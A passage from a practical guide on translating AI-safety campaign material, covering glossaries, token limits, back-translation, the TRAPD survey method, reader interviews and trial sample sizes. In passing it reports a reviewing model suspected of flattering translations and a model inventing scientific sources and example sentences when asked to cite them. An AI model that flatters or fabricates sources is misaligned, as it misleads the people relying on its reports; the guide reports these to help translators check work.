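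Another model then scored how well each translation suited its purpose, from 0 to 100. For a mid-sized model, the average across five languages rose from 74 without the instruction to 85 with it. The scoring model was always given the instruction, which put translations made without it at a disadvantage, but any translator who doesn't know a text's purpose has the same disadvantage. The gains were largest for conversation (about 16 points) and very small for how-to guides (about 3). A brief will therefore probably improve the tone of a speech or a social media post much more than that of a policy report, where it is mainly useful for telling the translator what they may change.

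The same research is a reason to check tone separately from accuracy. Native speakers rated 160 translations in each of the five languages on both, and the two scores differed by more than 20 points for 12% of them. One rater gave a Khmer translation full marks for meaning but only 50 for suitability, and wrote, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh."

The translator also needs the glossary from the start. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports tests in which systems used the expected term 70% to 80% of the time without a glossary and 78% to 90% with one. With a glossary, they also varied their wording less, which is a drawback in an essay but mostly an advantage for technical terms. Some of the remaining mismatches may have been acceptable synonyms, but somebody should still search the finished draft for every glossary term. In Polish, this means searching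 for stems such as *dostosowywani-*, to catch every form of *dostosowywanie* ("alignment").

A glossary has to specify which translation to use, not just list options. When Claude Sonnet 4 made its own glossary for the 2025 trial described below, it listed *dostosowywanie* as its second choice and then never used it.

### One essay in 17 languages

For the trial, Claude first read all of *Keep the Future Human* and wrote a summary and a glossary for each language. It then translated one chapter at a time, using the same summary and glossary each time, and a program joined the chapters. The languages ranged from Spanish and Mandarin to Latvian and Malay. The trial cost about $45, or less than $3 per language, including the cost of having Claude write the software.

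Readers found the translations mostly accurate but stiff. The French reader thought the translation kept all the content but was soulless, and expected to recognise it as machine-made in a blind test. The writer, who is fluent in Dutch, found the Dutch version clunky and too literal, even after some attempts to improve the instructions. The Danish version kept switching between the English word "alignment" and a Danish one, which the glossary should have prevented. No fluent reader checked most of the versions, including the Korean and the Arabic, so their quality is unknown.

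Some translations were also incomplete. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and the writer had capped the output at about 16,000 tokens per chapter. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. The first chapter took 1,051 tokens in English, 1,464 in Spanish, 2,541 in Arabic and 3,309 in Greek. If those ratios hold for the rest of the essay, a chapter of 6,000 English tokens would need about 8,400 in Spanish, which fits under the cap, but almost 19,000 in Greek, so the Greek translation would stop before the end.

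Raising the cap fixes this, but a group has to notice the problem first, and someone who can't read Greek may not realise that a chapter ends mid-argument. They can check in a minute by comparing the number of headings and paragraphs with the original.

The writer also asked a second model, GPT-4o, to criticise each translation. Its replies always included suggestions but also described the translations as mostly fine, which the writer suspected was flattery.

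### How well newer models handle terms and tone

Models have improved since that trial, but models from late 2025 still had trouble finding the right specialist term. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, gave four models 80 terms from language technology and 80 from earth science to translate into French. A professional translator checked the answers against databases and collections of specialist texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5.2 was in the middle. Most answers were right or gave a translator a good starting point, but a few were absurd. One model translated the noun "aligner", a tool that matches sentences between languages, as a French verb.

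The models often remained confident about wrong answers, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When Minder and colleagues told Claude to give a scientific source and an example sentence for each term, and not to invent any, most of the sources did not exist and the researchers could find none of the sentences. Claude's translations also became less accurate, although one run isn't enough to establish that the extra instruction was the cause. A translator who asks a model where a term comes from therefore needs to open the source and check that the term appears in it.

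Looking a term up is more reliable than letting several models vote on it. When Liu and colleagues tested three older systems, at least two of them agreed on only about 40% of AI terms in most languages. Newer systems may agree more often, but they could all produce the same bad translation.

Machine-translation researchers seem to hold a similar view of where the difficulty lies. The paper on the terminology contest at their main conference in October 2026 was subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. A campaign group that supplies its own glossary has therefore already done the hard part by finding the terms.

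The evidence on tone is mixed. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of how AI systems use what they remember about a person, reports human ratings of a machine translation of its material. The translation scored 0.98 out of 1 for keeping the original tone and 0.99 for style. However, reviewers could give only 0 or 1, and they gave 1 even if the tone was "somewhat diluted". The scores show that the model hardly ever lost the tone completely, but a stiff translation like the French one above could have earned full marks.

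Text that a model writes from scratch, such as a Spanish leaflet, may still sound as stiff as a translation. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for "translationese", the unnatural style typical of translations, in texts that models had written themselves. It appeared in every language studied and was weakest in English.

### Human, machine or both

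Yudkowsky and Soares's institute set a much higher standard for the online supplement to their book. It asked for professional translators, whom it was prepared to pay, and fluent second readers. It didn't object to professionals using language models to work faster, but wanted several skilled people to read both the original and the translation. Many volunteers did not meet that standard because they would have just run the text through a model.

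Its reasons were that translating nuanced material accurately takes subtle skill, and that it did not want to send thousands of people to hundreds of pages it could not verify that it endorsed. Better models weaken the first reason but not the second. If nobody at the institute reads Vietnamese, its staff cannot tell an excellent Vietnamese translation from a subtly wrong one, so they need someone they trust to check it.

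Meeting the standard takes a lot of work at this scale. The institute listed eight languages and expected 150,000 to 300,000 words, so the full job would come to 1.2 to 2.4 million translated words. If a second reader checks 1,000 words an hour, each language needs 150 to 300 hours, or four to eight weeks of full-time work. A 500-word leaflet takes half an hour to check, so a small group has no good reason to skip the check.

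A small test from 2022 gives some direct evidence for combining people and machines. The organiser of the German project on longtermism compared a pure machine translation with one by a translator who used AI. The translator's version was easy to recognise and much better, which saved a lot of proofreading, though the gap would be smaller with today's machine translation. Knowledge of the subject also mattered. The organiser had to rewrite most of an article on pandemics because the translator had no background in biology.

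| Method | Strengths | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft | Tone, wordplay and judgement about the audience | Slow, expensive and dependent on one person's skill | Slogans, speeches, petitions and introductions |
| Machine draft that a person revises | Fast, and someone is responsible for every sentence | The reviser may keep stiff phrases because they are already there | Essays, reports and web pages that change often |
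| Machine draft alone | Almost free in any number of languages | Nobody knows which sentences are wrong | Private reading, or deciding what deserves a proper translation |

For most campaign material, the sensible default is a machine draft that a person thoroughly revises. This works only if the reviser feels free to discard sentences. If they are rewriting nearly every line, translating from scratch will be quicker.

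### What the second reader does

A second reader needs to read the translation twice, because finding errors and judging style require different kinds of attention. On the first reading, they compare it with the original line by line, checking for missing sentences, reversed negatives, wrong numbers, and changes such as "would" becoming "will". On the second, they put the original away and read the translation aloud. If possible, a different person should do the second reading, since anyone who has just read the English will understand awkward sentences more easily than the audience will.

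A translation that reads more naturally can be less accurate. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) analysed 130,486 paragraphs from 106 translated novels. The more a paragraph resembled original writing rather than a translation, the lower it tended to score for faithfulness to the source. The link held for human translators and Google Translate but was weaker for a newer model. Software produced both scores and the texts were fiction, so the finding may not apply fully to an essay about AI. Still, it suggests that somebody should check the meaning again after improving the style.

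Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested nine models on revising literary translations in seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency and did little for accuracy. When one model revised its translation without seeing the original, fluency rose by 2.0 points on a 100-point scale and accuracy fell by 3.8, even though it was told to keep the meaning. With the original available, fluency rose by 2.6 points and accuracy hardly changed. So a group that asks a model to make a draft "sound more natural" should give it the English original as well.

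Tan and colleagues also found that models generally did best when they translated a long passage in one go and then revised it sentence by sentence with the whole text available, a method that takes little effort to copy.

A model can also serve as an additional reader, but its results should be treated with caution. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks models agreed with human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, but agreement varied substantially between language pairs and subjects. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o caught 185 of the 289 terminology errors in students' translations, missing more than a third.

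Models can also disagree about how many errors a text contains. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a project on translating science into African languages, had two models judge the same translations. They largely agreed about which translations were fluent, but one reported seven to eleven times as many errors as the other. For grammar and word choice, the more errors one model found in a translation, the fewer the other tended to find. A model's error count therefore means little by itself. The model's list of suspicious sentences is more useful because a person can check each one.

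### Why back-translation misses errors

In back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the original translates the translation back into English, and the group compares the two English versions. The method is attractive because people who don't know the other language can take part. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommended it for translating health questionnaires, and many people still consider it the standard check.

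It can fail in both directions. These are invented but realistic examples in Polish:

| Original | Polish draft | Back into English | Apparent result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | *wyrównanie AI* | AI alignment | Correct | Poor, because ordinary readers think of levelling |
| AI alignment | *dostosowywanie AI* | Adapting AI | Wrong | Good, because Polish specialists use this term |
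| AI that nobody can switch off | *AI, którą każdy może wyłączyć* | AI that anyone can switch off | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first row, the back-translator sees *wyrównanie* next to "AI", guesses the original English phrase, and writes "alignment". Skilled translators are especially likely to do this because working out what the writer meant is part of their job. Language models are too, because the phrase "AI alignment" appears many times in their training text. A Polish reader who has never heard the English phrase can't make that guess and sees only the word for levelling a floor.

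The second row is a false alarm. A group that trusted the result might replace a good term with a bad one, and the next back-translation would then match the original perfectly. Translations that stay close to the English do better in back-translation, but that closeness also makes them stiff. Back-translation also misses problems of tone, because the back-translator normally writes ordinary English even when the Polish is clumsy.

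*Overview* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), part of a guide to international surveys, no longer recommends back-translation and considers it out of line with current research. Back-translation can still find gross errors, such as a missing paragraph or the reversed meaning in the third row, so it is a reasonable emergency check for a group with no second reader. The group should ask the back-translator to be literal and to explain any word whose everyday meaning differs from its technical one. The back-translator might then note that *wyrównanie* is also used for levelling floors.

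### How survey researchers translate

Researchers who survey people in many countries have strong reasons to translate carefully, because the effect of one mistranslated word can look like a difference in opinion. Mohler and colleagues describe a comparison of health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States in which inconsistent translations of the answer "fair" changed the distribution of answers and made the countries harder to compare.

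The method they recommend is called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. It works as follows:

1. **Translation.** At least two people translate the text independently and note any doubts.
2. **Review.** A reviewer meets both translators, and they build one version from the two drafts.
3. **Adjudication.** One person with the authority to decide settles whatever is still in dispute.
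4. **Pretesting.** The team tries the text on members of the intended audience and revises it.
5. **Documentation.** Everyone records the decisions and the reasons for them at each step.

Translators' choices are easier to notice when there are two drafts. If one translator writes *wyrównanie* and the other writes *dostosowywanie*, the team has to discuss the term, whereas a reviewer with only one draft might not question it. Discussing the wording aloud as a group also exposes phrases that look fine on paper but that nobody would say, which is useful for speeches and slogans.

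Mohler and colleagues argue that the team method costs no more than other approaches. That is plausible for a questionnaire, which is short, but two drafts of a 300,000-word website would cost more than one. Mohler and colleagues also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each translator translates part of the text, preferably with some overlap. A campaign could get two drafts of the title, petition, opening and key terms, and one of everything else.

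They also suggest asking a new translator to deliver the first 10% of the work early, so that the coordinator can correct problems before the translator repeats them in the rest of the text. They recommend translating every version from the original. A group that wants Spanish and Catalan versions of an English text should translate both from English, since a Catalan version made from the Spanish would repeat any mistakes in the Spanish.

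Small groups will be tempted to skip documentation more than any other step. *Documenting Survey Translation* (2020) is a guide devoted to this step. A campaign can manage by recording its decisions about difficult sentences, just as it records decisions about terms in its glossary.

### Asking readers to say it back

Translators and reviewers know too much about AI to notice everything that will confuse a newcomer, so the text has to be tested on some real readers. Survey researchers do this through interviews known as cognitive testing. The *Translation Guidelines* of the Washington Group, which designs survey questions on disability, describe it as a way to find out how people understand a question and arrive at their answer.

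An interview about a leaflet takes about 20 minutes. The reader goes through it once, without help, and puts it away. The interviewer then asks:

- "How would you explain this to a friend?"
- "What does the leaflet want you to do?"
- "Who do you think wrote it, and why?"
- "How likely do the writers think it is that this will happen?"

Afterwards, the interviewer shows the text again, points to a few words and asks what comes to mind. Asking "Did you understand it?" doesn't help, because most people will say yes to be polite.

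Suppose a Polish leaflet warns about *niedostosowana AI*, meant as "misaligned AI", and a reader who is asked in an interview to explain the warning says that some chatbots have the wrong settings. The reader has missed the warning despite understanding every word, and an accuracy check would probably not find this problem. The interviewer shouldn't correct the reader during the interview, since people who receive the leaflet will have to understand it without help.

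Some test readers will understand the message but not be persuaded by it. A reader may restate the warning perfectly and then add that the government will surely deal with it. Changing the words won't help, so the group has to reconsider its argument. The test readers should also be like the intended audience, because friends of the translator who already worry about AI will understand even an unclear translation.

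### How many people a trial needs

Interviews show how people understand a text, but not which of two versions persuades more people. That takes a trial in which chance decides who reads which version. Suppose 50% of people who read version A of a Polish leaflet agree that governments should restrict superintelligence, and the group hopes that version B will raise this to 55%. The number of people needed for each version is roughly:

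n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the share of people who agree, about 0.5, and *d* is the difference the group wants to detect, 0.05. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% level, which means that if the versions were equally good, only 5% of such trials would wrongly find a difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if there really is a five-point difference, 80% of such trials will find it. The result is:

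n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

The trial therefore needs about 1,570 people per version, or 3,140 altogether.

Showing that a message works better in one country than in another takes a much larger trial. Suppose version B raises agreement by five points in Poland and not at all in Germany. To detect that difference, researchers have to subtract one country's estimated effect from the other's, and both estimates contain random error. This doubles the number of people needed for each version in each country to about 3,140, or some 12,500 in all for two versions in two countries.

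| Difference to detect | People per version, one country | People per version in each of two countries | Total for two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,500 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 20 points | 100 | 200 | 800 |

The large samples required in the last column explain why there is so little good evidence about which arguments suit which countries. A campaign might run a trial with 1,570 people per version in each country, find a clear effect in Poland and no clear effect in Germany, and conclude that the message works only in Poland. This is a common mistake, because the two estimates could differ that much by chance. The campaign has to test the difference between the countries directly, using those larger samples.

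Testers can rank messages with fewer people by having each person compare many of them, as in Seismic's test, but this doesn't measure whether the messages change anybody's opinion. Online advertisements can reach thousands of people cheaply, but advertising systems often show each version to the people most likely to click on it, so the audiences for two versions may differ from the start.

A group that can afford to test each version on 200 people can detect a difference of about 14 points or more. Two wordings of the same argument will rarely differ that much, so a trial of this size will usually find no difference even if one version is better.

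Fifteen interviews are a better use of a small group's time, because finding a common misunderstanding takes far fewer people. If a share *q* of the audience misunderstands a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of 15 readers will do so is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁵. That chance is 96% for a misunderstanding that affects one reader in five, 79% for one in ten, and 54% for one in twenty. The interviews will probably reveal any common problem, and the group can often find a fix in the reader's own words.

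Fifteen readers are too few to measure how common a misunderstanding is. If three of them think that *niedostosowana* refers to settings, the share of the whole audience who would think so could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Even if none of the 15 misunderstands a sentence, up to 18% of the audience still might. These figures also assume that the readers are a random sample of the audience, which is never quite true.

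Interviewing 15 people in three rounds of five, and fixing the text between rounds, is usually better than interviewing all 15 about the same draft. The first few readers tend to run into the same obvious problems, and hearing about them ten more times adds little. Later rounds also test the corrections, which can introduce new errors.

### Correcting it after release

Some errors will remain after checking and testing, so each translated page should give an address for reporting them and state which version of the English text it follows. One person should be assigned to answer reports, since people tend not to take responsibility for a shared inbox.

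How to correct a translation depends on the mistake. The group can fix a spelling mistake without comment. If the correction changes the meaning, for example from "will" to "could", adding a dated note at the bottom of the page is fairer to people who have already quoted the text. Nobody should alter a petition that people have signed. If the demand in its translation differs from the one in the original, the organisers have to tell the signatories and ask them to sign again.

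Changing a translation can also prevent comparisons over time. Mohler and colleagues cite the World Values Survey, in which new translations in later rounds made it impossible to follow trends in some countries. A group that asks readers the same question every year should therefore introduce an improved translation by giving half the respondents the old wording and half the new for at least one round.

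When the English page changes, it is safer to have a model translate only the paragraphs that changed, using the current translation and the glossary. Retranslating the whole page is easier, but it discards every correction that readers and revisers have made, so old errors can return. Someone should then read the new paragraphs in context, because a sentence elsewhere on the page may refer to something that is no longer there.
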